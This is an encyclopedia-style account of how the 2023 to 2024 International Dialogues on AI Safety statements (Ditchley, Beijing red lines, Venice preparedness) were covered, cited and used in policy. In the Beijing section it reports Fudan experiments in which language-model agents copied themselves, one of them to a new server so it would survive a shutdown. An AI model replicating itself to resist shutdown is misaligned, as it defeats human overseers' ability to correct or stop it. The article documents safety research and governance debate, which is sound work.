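# How the International Dialogues on AI Safety statements were received, 2023 to 2025

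## The dialogues and the first statement, Ditchley Park 2023

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where senior scientists from China, North America, Europe and elsewhere discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence and sign a joint statement. Four computer scientists founded the series in 2023. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). They held the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Meetings followed in Beijing and Venice (2024), Shanghai (2025) and London (2026).

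The founders address their statements to governments and AI developers. There are four kinds of evidence of how those audiences responded, and they carry different weight. Press coverage shows that an editor found a statement newsworthy, and citation shows that a later writer found it useful. Adoption, where a government or company does what the signatories asked, would count for most but is the hardest to establish, because officials may have taken the same idea from somewhere else. The organisers' own claims of influence come from people with a stake in the answer.

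### How the meetings work

Participants write the statement at the meeting. At the London session, scientists and governance experts drafted and signed a consensus text over three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The Ditchley meeting also lasted three days, from 18 to 20 October 2023. Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) reports that more than 20 people attended but only some of them signed. The published text has 19 signatories, four from Chinese institutions. The organisers did not name the attendees who did not sign.

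Diplomats call meetings of this sort Track II talks, in which private experts discuss a matter of state without speaking for their governments, though they may have close contacts there. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) explains how to run such talks on AI. It was published on 31 October, the same day as the Ditchley statement. Fynn Heide had helped to develop the Ditchley meeting and signed its statement, so the guide is a fair indication of the organisers' thinking, though it is not an account of IDAIS. It recommends the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. It also recommends inviting people from third countries, so that outsiders are less likely to see the event as a contest between the United States and China.

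The guide's case for publishing a joint text is that developers or officials in one country may hold back from safety measures because they expect none from the other. If experts in both countries publicly declare the same worry, that expectation becomes a weaker reason to hold back. The argument depends on people in both countries hearing about the declaration, so press coverage matters more to a Track II statement than it might seem.

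The guide's main precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to discuss nuclear arms. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States partly because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans regarded as sympathetic to communism. The present organisers of IDAIS say that they take no funding from corporate AI labs. Organisers have less control over participants' ties to their governments. Soviet participants at Pugwash had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs, and Guest and colleagues expected the same of Chinese participants in AI dialogues. They thought this might limit what those participants could say and affect how others interpreted it. One of their examples was the Beijing Academy of AI, which develops frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time)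 and receives funding from the central and municipal governments. Its chairman, HongJiang Zhang, signed the Ditchley statement. After the Shanghai meeting, people openly disputed whether Chinese signatures reflect state policy.

Supporters of such meetings think scientists can still achieve what officials cannot. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that scientists work from evidence and can admit uncertainty more easily than politicians, who are under pressure to sound sure. It also warns that scientific venues are subject to political influence, and that policymakers can co-opt or reframe expert advice for their own purposes.

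FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, organised and facilitated the first meeting (FAR.AI, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, 2023). Its partners were the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private discussions of public affairs at Ditchley Park. Heide and Conor McGurk, who had worked on the meeting with FAR.AI, later founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which now runs the series. According to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, SAIF began as a project within FAR.AI's legal and financial structure and separated from it in the second half of 2024. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, who also signed the Ditchley statement, joined the SAIF board in a personal capacity, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

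### What the signatories asked for

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the full text of the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories warned of misuse, writing that users could easily bypass the safety filters of existing systems and that frontier systems might soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw "a serious risk" of loss of control in future systems, meaning that people could no longer correct, restrain or shut them down. Even systems that did what their designers intended could, they wrote, destabilise existing institutions. They concluded that, taken together, these dangers mean AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

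Their demands were specific:

- Governments should require registration for "the creation, sale or use of models above a certain capability threshold". This would extend to open-source copies and derivatives.
- Governments should require developers of frontier models to undergo "independent third-party audits evaluating their information security and model safety". They should also monitor large data centres and track AI incidents, and developers should have to share their risk assessments with the authorities.
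- There should be clear red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system may ever show. Crossing one should "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including all copies. Developers of the most advanced models should satisfy regulators, during training and before release, that their systems will not cross the lines.
- Leading developers should commit to spending at least "one third of their AI R&D on AI safety". Government agencies should fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

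The text does not list the red lines or give a figure for the capability threshold. Five months later, the participants in Beijing addressed the missing list of red lines.

The Chinese version is firmer than the English in at least two places. It uses 将 ("will") where the English says that AI "may" pose an existential risk. It also says that developers must prove their systems are safe to obtain the regulator's approval, which comes close to a licence, whereas the English says that they "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that the systems are safe. The Chinese also specifies that the one-third share refers to research funds, which English readers have to infer. The organisers have not publicly explained the differences, which may only reflect a hurried translation, but they mean that the statement's two main audiences read slightly different content.

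The figure of one third had already appeared in "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", an article that 24 researchers, including Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, published that same month. It asked large technology companies and public funders for the same share. Any later use of the figure is therefore weak evidence that someone had read the Ditchley statement.

### Coverage in the week of the summit

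The organisers released the text on 31 October, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) described the summit as the end of "a busy couple of weeks in AI". China's presence at Bletchley was the bigger diplomatic story. The Japan Times (2023) reported that a Chinese vice minister had joined American and European leaders there, a first for Western efforts of this kind, and that China had agreed to work with them on managing AI risk.

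The *Financial Times* opened its story with the Chinese academics who had signed, several of whom it described as attendees of the summit. It called Yao one of China's most prominent computer scientists. It judged the proposals "more focused on existential risk" than Biden's order, which also dealt with algorithmic discrimination and effects on the labour market. It drew the same contrast with the European Union's draft AI Act, which was concerned with rights such as privacy.

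Judging by the extract in *The actual statement*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the newspaper's summary differed from the English text in three ways. It changed one third to 30 per cent, which is harmless, and "may pose" to "will pose", which is also the wording of the Chinese version. More seriously, it changed the "international coordination process" that the signatories wanted to an "international regulatory body". Unlike a coordination process, a regulator can compel compliance, so the newspaper's readers saw a more radical proposal than the one the scientists had signed.

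Searches have turned up no other English-language newspaper report of the statement. The only Chinese-language report they turned up was by Tsinghua AIR, which printed the full text in both languages beneath a list of the best-known signatories. Zhang headed that institute and had co-convened the meeting, so the report was the organisers' publicity rather than press coverage. If a joint statement is meant to let each country know that the other's experts are worried, there is very little evidence that this one did so in China in 2023.

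Specialists took slightly more notice. The few comments on the LessWrong thread concerned the spending demand. One reader welcomed it as the first time they had seen safety expressed as a budgetary commitment, and another comment cited the earlier article with the same figure. An archived copy of a post on a related forum, with the same newspaper extract, shows no comments.

*AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, gave the fullest contemporary analysis. It noted that China already required companies to register algorithms and undergo security reviews, but that these rules did not focus on the safety of frontier models. The Ditchley proposals would thus have extended existing rules. The newsletter called the spending share "a powerful proposal" and predicted that the Chinese convenors' standing would make it more appealing in China.

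### Governments, companies and later citation

Events soon tested that prediction. In late November 2023 Zhang called for AI companies to devote 10 per cent of capital to safety, according to Sixth Tone, an English-language news outlet in Shanghai. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China who had recently launched an AI start-up, proposed assigning at least a fifth of researchers to it. The statement had asked for a share of research budgets, so the three proposals cannot be ranked exactly. Still, within about a month of the statement's release, Zhang, one of its four convenors, was publicly using a different and apparently less demanding formula. But Chinese industry figures were now debating a minimum share for safety, which was the general idea behind the demand.

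No government or company at Bletchley is known to have commented on the statement, though the summit's output overlaps with it in places. China, 27 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, resolving to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The Chinese vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, called for AI to remain under human control, in language that resembles the scientists'. He was referring to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had announced on 18 October, the day the Ditchley meeting began. Nobody had drafted the statement by then, so the Chinese position on human control cannot have come from it.

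The Ditchley signatories had asked for mandatory audits, including in China, and the summit's outcome on testing fell well short of that. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU, together with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on the safety of new models. The document is a chair's statement, not a law, and China is not among the countries it lists.

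At Bletchley, the British government commissioned Bengio, a founder of IDAIS, to lead an international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, as the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023) announced. The commission shows that the government trusted Bengio, but not that it adopted anything in the Ditchley statement, which did not request such a report. Several signatories were dissatisfied with progress half a year later. In May 2024, the University of Oxford (2024) publicised a paper by a group that included Yao, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang, Dawn Song and Gillian Hadfield, under a headline saying that world leaders still needed to wake up to AI risks.

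Later writers have given the statement modest attention. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites Chinese figures' participation in international forums and publications when it explains how China came to set up a counterpart to Western AI safety institutes. Its two examples from 2023 are the Bletchley summit and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction, not the Ditchley statement.

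The strongest claim that the Ditchley text had influence comes from a report by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* cites the "Ditchley Statement" by name and adds that statements of this kind "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations", but it names no negotiation. The footnote to that sentence cites a 2025 paper on topics for US–China dialogues, whose first author, Saad Siddiqui, works at the Safe AI Forum. The report shows that a UN agency considered the text worth recording. But its source for the claim of influence comes from the organisers' own circle, so the claim should count as theirs until someone names a negotiation. In 2023 the organisers wrote that the meeting was meant to "inform intergovernmental processes", without claiming that it had.

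### The objection about present harms

Many people who work on AI policy object that warnings of extinction distract from harms that are already happening. They argue that political attention and research money are limited, and that ministers faced with both problems will neglect discrimination by automated systems, however well documented, in favour of a threat to the whole species. No published criticism of the Ditchley statement on these grounds has surfaced, although the contrast the *Financial Times* drew with American and European rules could be used to make one.

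In the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, four British academies called for systems to address both AI's immediate effects on lives and livelihoods and longer-term concerns about existential risk. The Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, an account of a more recent gathering, reports stronger concern about neglecting present harms. For many participants, particularly those from the Global South, safety primarily meant addressing biased outputs, discriminatory systems, misinformation and the erosion of trust in institutions. Some feared that too much emphasis on frontier risks would lead people to gloss over existing harms.

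The nearest thing to a reply from the signatories was an article that Yao and Zhang had already co-written that October, calling for action on ongoing harms, such as misinformation and discrimination, as well as preparation for emerging ones. On this view the two tasks do not compete. Some of the Ditchley measures support it, since a government that tracks AI incidents would learn about present failures as well as future ones. But this reply addresses the charge of indifference better than the worry about scarce attention, and it fits the article better than the statement. Misinformation is the only one of those ongoing harms that the Ditchley signatories mentioned. Their spending demand was also narrower. The article's demand for a third of research budgets covered "safety and ethical use", while the Ditchley demand covered only AI safety, so a company could have met it in full while spending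 very little on discrimination.

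## The Beijing statement on red lines, March 2024

The Ditchley signatories had called for red lines without listing any. At the second dialogue, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines. The Safe AI Forum organised the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI).

### The five lines and how to enforce them

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed the lines as a way for countries to coordinate, and said that later dialogues would add to the list:

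- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system may be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies as well as new systems "of similar or greater abilities".
- Power seeking: no system may "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: no system may "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
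- Cyberattacks: no system may be capable of carrying out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses" or comparable damage.
- Deception: no system may be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand its likelihood or capability" of breaking one of the other four rules.

The deception line protects the rest, because regulators cannot rely on tests of a system that can mislead them about its own abilities.

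The signatories left most of the enforcement to governments. They called on each country to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and on national regulators to adopt requirements that match across borders. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its regulations. Multilateral institutions would have powers to enforce the red lines and would also ensure that the benefits of AI were widely shared.

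Developers would have to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. The signatories repeated the Ditchley demand that developers and government funders spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They did not set the registration thresholds or say who would conduct the audit. They left out the Ditchley demand that a system that crosses a line be shut down immediately.

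### Who signed

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories. Thirteen were based in China, compared with four of the 19 at Ditchley. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner from the University of Toronto, signed for the first time. So did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who works on AI governance. The signatories included the host institution's founding chairman, HongJiang Zhang, its current chairman, Huang Tiejun, and its director, Wang Zhongyuan.

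Chinese companies were also represented, which they had not been at Ditchley. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, signed, as did Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, thought these two names notable because neither man had previously expressed major concern about frontier risks. It added that the statement bound nobody, so their companies had not committed themselves to any concrete measure. (The newsletter also counted British officials among the signatories, but the list has none.)

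No employee of a leading American or European AI developer signed the Beijing statement. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice statement six months later, according to the list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

### Press coverage

As in 2023, the *Financial Times* had the main story, which Today in the Markets reposted as *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks*. The story opened by comparing the cooperation the scientists wanted with the Cold War effort to avoid nuclear conflict. The scientists had made this comparison themselves, writing that coordination between scientists and governments "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" and that humanity needed to coordinate again.

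The story quotes four of the five red lines. The reposted version leaves out the one on deception and all of the enforcement measures, which were more contentious than the red lines themselves. These measures included a proposal to shut non-compliant countries out of global markets.

Technology outlets repeated the comparison within days. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) used the newspaper's hyphenated spelling "co-ordination" in its quotations, which suggests it copied them from the newspaper. It restored the deception line and quoted one signatory, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, on the "remarkable agreement" he had found at the meeting. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) reprinted the list under its original headings. The discussion site Slashdot posted an extract from the newspaper story.

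Two Chinese signatories promoted the general idea of red lines at home. Xue Lan told *China Newsweek*, a magazine under a state news agency, that countries had an obvious common interest in agreeing on bottom lines for AI, and suggested global rules like those for civil aviation safety. HongJiang Zhang called for AI not to cross certain red lines at the China Development Forum, where officials meet foreign experts and executives. AI Safety in China, which reported both men's remarks, does not mention either of them citing the Beijing statement. It noted that HongJiang Zhang now suggested spending at least 10 or 15 per cent of AI research budgets on safety. He had just signed his second demand for one third. Ya-Qin Zhang had made a similar retreat after Ditchley.

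### The reaction of Chinese officials

According to the organisers' account, FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee. They presented the red lines, and officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". FAR.AI does not name or quote the officials, so an outsider cannot check this claim.

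The *Financial Times* also reported that Chinese officials had taken part, and called their presence "a signal of tacit official endorsement". Their attendance is also consistent with the view of a commenter on Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, who disagreed and argued that it meant only that the government was watching. The commenter wrote that during the Cold War both governments had been unhappy about contact between American and Soviet physicists and had monitored it.

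Public evidence from the following weeks does little to settle the matter. On 24 March Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had represented China at Bletchley, gave a speech on AI governance at the China Development Forum. He mentioned threats to humanity's common interests, but AI Safety in China found no new official position in the speech.

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards had raised similar concerns before the scientists met. At the end of February 2024, it issued a document telling providers of generative AI to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves, as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). A later Chinese text that mentions self-replication or deception was therefore not necessarily influenced by the scientists. Ya-Qin Zhang has since said, in *Scientists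 Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements in forming their policies, but he is a co-founder of the series.

### The Seoul summit and Zhipu

In May 2024, Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, told the ministers' session of the AI summit in Seoul that the Beijing dialogue had reached consensus on five red lines. He mentioned deception and autonomous replication. He asked governments to agree on red lines, test for early signs that a model was approaching one, and prepare responses.

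The ministers' own statement from Seoul lists "autonomous replication or adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" among possible severe risks. The Beijing text had similar wording, "without explicit human approval and assistance". This is the closest match between the red lines and an intergovernmental text, but it falls short of adoption because the ministers described a risk and did not prohibit anything. Researchers had also been using the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" since 2023, and nobody involved in the drafting has named the Beijing statement as a source.

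At the same summit, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model that they could not keep below that level. Zhang Peng had signed the Beijing statement two months before, and the two decisions may be connected.

A Zhipu employee signed the Beijing statement before the company signed the Seoul commitments, but that order does not show that the first led to the second. The other 15 companies made the same commitments without having an employee among the Beijing signatories, and ByteDance, which did have one, did not sign in Seoul. The commitments also let each company choose its own thresholds, so Zhipu could honour them without accepting any of the five red lines. A company that wanted to be taken seriously abroad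 had reason to sign both documents, whether or not the first affected the second.

Zhipu has remained interested in the subject. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice statement. In November 2026 the company, now called Z.AI, and Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers how to manage the risks of models that anyone can download. Three Z.AI employees are among its named contributors.

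Western laboratories had adopted comparable limits before the scientists met. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework date from 2023. OpenAI's document already counted a model's ability to survive and replicate with minimal human instruction as a critical risk. A self-replication threshold in a Western company's later policy is therefore more likely to come from the company's own earlier work than from the Beijing statement.

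The US Commerce Department has since limited exports of American technology to two of the institutions involved. It added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025 and BAAI in March 2025, citing military grounds both times. The listings were part of the wider American effort to slow China's progress in AI and were not a reaction to the statement.

### How researchers have used the red lines

Some authors cite the statement only to show that a consensus exists. Wasil and Durgin collected public remarks by American and Chinese experts and officials to see whether the two countries shared concerns about extreme risks. Under the heading of joint statements, they quote the opening of the Beijing text and its Cold War passage but not the five red lines. They quote the Ditchley text instead as an example of a red line. They looked specifically for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection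 cannot show how common that view is in either country. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise quotes the statement's appeal for coordination in a footnote.

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), researchers at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, built on the list in *Towards AI-45° Law*. They argue that safety should improve at the same rate as capability. On a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, ideal progress is a line at 45 degrees. They name the five Beijing red lines and place them far below that line, where systems are very capable and poorly secured. They also add "yellow lines" as early-warning thresholds. A model needs only basic tests until it crosses a yellow line, after which it needs much stronger assurances.

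A red line in the Beijing text is a behaviour or ability that no system may have, but on the graph it is an imbalance between capability and safety. Developers could therefore, in principle, make a very capable system acceptable by making it safer. Two of the paper's four authors, Chao Yang and Chaochao Lu, had signed the Venice statement three months earlier, so the paper does not show that the idea had spread beyond people involved in the dialogues.

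In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI released a risk management framework for developers that uses the red and yellow lines. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a model that approaches a yellow line needs extra protection and oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face limits on further development or release. One red line concerns making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, and the framework prescribes benchmarks to test for it.

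The laboratory applied the method to current models in seven areas of risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that no model had crossed a red line, though most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, a risk not on the Beijing list. The report attributes its approach to the AI-45° Law, so the laboratory's tests can be traced back to the Beijing statement through the 2024 paper.

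Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether existing systems could do what the first red line forbids. They reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two systems, built on models from Meta and Alibaba, could copy themselves. A larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), cites the Beijing statement and quotes its red line on replication.

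The researchers connected 32 models to software that let them run commands on a computer. They told each system to copy itself to another machine it could access, without instructions on how to do so, and ran ten trials per model. A trial succeeded if it produced a separate, running copy with the same functions. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. Success rates rose with model size, from 10 per cent at 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent at 123 billion.

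Whether these systems crossed the Beijing red line is debatable. They had no human assistance, but the researchers had told them to replicate, which is a form of approval. Another test came closer to what the signatories feared. The researchers told a system built on an Alibaba model to keep itself running during an upgrade that would shut it down permanently, and it copied itself to a new server. Nobody had told it to replicate, although the upgrade notice gave its risk of self-replication as the reason for the shutdown.

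OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on component tasks, such as installing a language model on a server, and concluded that the risk was low. Pan and colleagues blame the difference partly on the companies' failure to publish enough detail about their test software. Xudong Pan, one of the study's lead authors, later signed the 2025 Shanghai statement.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

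In September 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Global call for AI red lines*, more than 200 politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to create an independent body to implement them. Bengio, Russell and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had all signed the Beijing statement, supported the call.

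The shared supporters are the clearest connection between the two texts. The Global Call leaves open which red lines should be adopted. Its examples overlap with the five Beijing lines on autonomous replication and the design of biological weapons, but they also include social scoring, mass surveillance and AI systems that impersonate people. The last three are ways people use AI, whereas the Beijing list is mostly about what AI systems themselves do. Leaving the choice open probably made it easier to gather signatures, but it also postponed the argument over definitions.

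In January 2025, Russell told China Daily, a state newspaper, that the behavioural red lines he was proposing had come out of the dialogues.

### The objection that red lines are vague, unenforceable or premature

The Beijing list can be criticized as vague. It forbids systems to increase their power "unduly", to help weapon designers "substantially", to cause "serious" losses or to deceive "consistently", without defining these words. The replication line has no such qualifier, yet readers still interpret it differently. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes it in the introduction without the words "be able to". With those words, the line would prohibit a model that could copy itself, even if it never did.

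Their study is the best available evidence of what AI researchers think of red lines. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers asked about red lines for AI systems that automate AI research and, where relevant, about the Beijing wording.

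Opinion was divided, and even supporters of red lines saw practical problems. The article plots the answers by type of employer but gives no totals in its text. Its abstract describes the participants as "split", while its conclusion emphasises their scepticism more. The researchers invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the sample cannot show what the field believes. The results also don't cover the red lines on weapons or cyberattacks, which may be easier to define.

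A forecaster at a nonprofit told the interviewers that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it gets from the danger that prompted it. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check but is not itself the danger people fear. Russell has argued that simple attempts at self-replication are "relatively easy to define and check for algorithmically." He would ban even failed attempts, because they reveal an unacceptable intention. His version is easier to check than the Beijing line but much narrower, since the signatories wanted to cover any new system of similar ability that an AI builds without approval.

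Enforcement is the harder problem. A researcher at a leading AI company predicted that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and others thought verification would require unjustifiable surveillance. In 2024, commenters on Slashdot had made a related point about the Cold War comparison: other countries could detect a secret nuclear test, but a forbidden use of AI produces no equivalent signal.

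Defenders reply that developers should have to prove that their systems are safe. At the launch of the Global Call, Russell told reporters that companies could comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", where AGI means AI that matches human abilities in general. The Verge Today's *Ai global red lines extreme risk united nations* also reports that Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, said that voluntary pledges were not enough and that the world would eventually need an independent institution "with teeth". In Venice, the IDAIS signatories proposed that developers demonstrate to their own national authorities that they will not cross the Beijing lines.

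If developers bear the burden of proof, a company that says it cannot be sure its model is safe would have to wait. This does not help a government that suspects a rival of secretly training a dangerous model. For that case, the Beijing statement offers the threat of exclusion from global markets, which would matter to a company that sells abroad but not to a military laboratory.

Some participants also worried about timing. One former employee of a leading company said that drawing lines too early could hold back useful work, but they would be useless if drawn too late. The yellow lines from Shanghai partly address this concern by requiring more caution before a model reaches the prohibited level. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) offers another answer, recommending that governments monitor AI incidents and use the evidence to refine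 the lines over time.

Almost all interviewees favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. The Beijing signatories also wanted transparency, since registering large training runs would let governments know which advanced models exist. The signatories and the sceptics disagree mainly about whether governments should decide in advance what to do when a report is alarming.

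## The Venice statement on emergency preparedness, September 2024

The Beijing statement set out what AI systems must never do but left many details of enforcement open. The third dialogue, held in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, focused on enforcement. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. The scientists wrote their statement and then presented it to a group of policymakers that included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists 33 signatories, twelve of them based in China.

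### The three proposals

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) borrows the term "public good" from economics. People benefit from a public good whether or not they paid for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. The signatories do not define the term but use it in roughly this sense. A catastrophe could harm every country, so work that prevents one protects even countries that contributed nothing. The signatories therefore ask states to cooperate on safety and keep it "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over capabilities. Some journalists missed that the statement calls AI safety, not AI itself, a public good.

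The first proposal is for emergency preparedness agreements. Each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. A new international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that every state adopted, at minimum, model registration, disclosure, and tripwires. The statement does not define tripwires, but the word usually means warning signs, fixed in advance, that trigger a response. The authorities would also report incidents and draw up a global contingency plan. Later the body could help enforce safety standards, for instance by making market access conditional on compliance, an idea carried over from Beijing. In the longer term the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

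The second proposal, the Safety Assurance Framework, puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show their national authority that their systems will not cross red lines such as the five from Beijing. It would work in stages:

- Early-warning thresholds would mark the level of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below them would need only limited testing.
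- Above a threshold, the developer would submit a safety case, which the statement defines as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve it before further training or release.
- Before release, outside auditors would examine the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records.
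- After release, monitoring would continue. Automatic checks could shut a model down if someone ran it in a setting it was not meant for.

Two signatories of the Venice statement co-wrote the AI-45° Law, whose "yellow lines" work much like these thresholds. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's later risk framework may therefore draw on the Venice statement as well as the Beijing one.

The third proposal is for research on verifying developers' safety claims. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it through a series of global funds. The first aim would be to let states confirm a developer's test results without exposing the developer's secrets. Eventually, states might also use audits, software logs or mechanisms built into AI chips to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs.

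### Press coverage

The organisers released the statement on Monday 16 September. *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'* (Tobin, 2024), published in the *New York Times* that day, led with the call for a global system of oversight. It quoted Gillian Hadfield, a signatory from Johns Hopkins University, asking "who are you going to call?" if models began to improve themselves. The version that Portside reposted describes the national authorities and the international body but leaves out safety cases and the research funds. It also says that AI could overtake its makers "within a matter of years", whereas the statement says "the coming decades" and adds that many experts expect it imminently.

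The *New York Times* told readers more than the other outlets did about who was behind the statement. It reported that some of the Chinese institutions were state-funded and advised the government, that the billionaire Nicolas Berggruen owned the venue, and that his institute's president had signed the statement.

*Fortune* covered all three proposals a day later but made more mistakes. *AI could soon be beyond our control* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) opens with the scientists' appeal to governments to regulate AI together before it is too late. It dates the Beijing meeting to 2023, but the meeting took place in March 2024. It also says the scientists praised US–China talks in Geneva, which their statement never mentions, and that governments should treat AI, rather than AI safety, as a global public good. Its most misleading change is to describe the second proposal as a set of "pledges" by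 developers. Companies had already made voluntary promises in Seoul, and the Venice proposal was meant to make them prove their claims to a public authority.

Futurism, a technology news site, led with the warning that AI could surpass human intelligence. It left out safety cases, audits and verification, and placed Geoffrey Hinton at the "Turing Institute", apparently a confusion with his Turing Award. It was the only one of the four outlets to criticise the text, calling it "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might come about. The criticism is fair, since the statement names loss of control and malicious use but describes neither in detail. Futurism also noted that nobody had said whether the new international bodies would belong to the United Nations. It still thought the recommendations were probably good.

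The longest treatment was Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, in the Berggruen Institute's magazine *Noema*. It begins with the Pugwash conferences and prints the three recommendations at length. Gardels edits the magazine and co-founded the institute, which co-hosted the meeting, so the article counts as the organisers' publicity. It wrongly places the first dialogue at Bletchley Park instead of Ditchley Park. It also praises the scientists as "disinterested", although the signatories included employees of Anthropic and Zhipu.

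The text in *Noema* says the research funds should eventually amount to a third of AI research and development, whereas the final statement says "a significant fraction". Gardels probably had an earlier draft. If so, the signatories dropped the one-third figure at a late stage. They had demanded it at Ditchley and in Beijing, but two of their Chinese colleagues had already softened it in public.

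At least one outlet did no reporting of its own: IT-Online, a South African site, ran the organisers' press release almost word for word.

### Who used the proposals

The clearest policy use of the statement came in October 2024, when Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, urged David Lammy, then British foreign secretary, to take up the scientists' three proposals during Lammy's visit to China. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer 2024) does not name IDAIS or Venice, but it sets out the proposals in the same order and nearly the same words as the statement.

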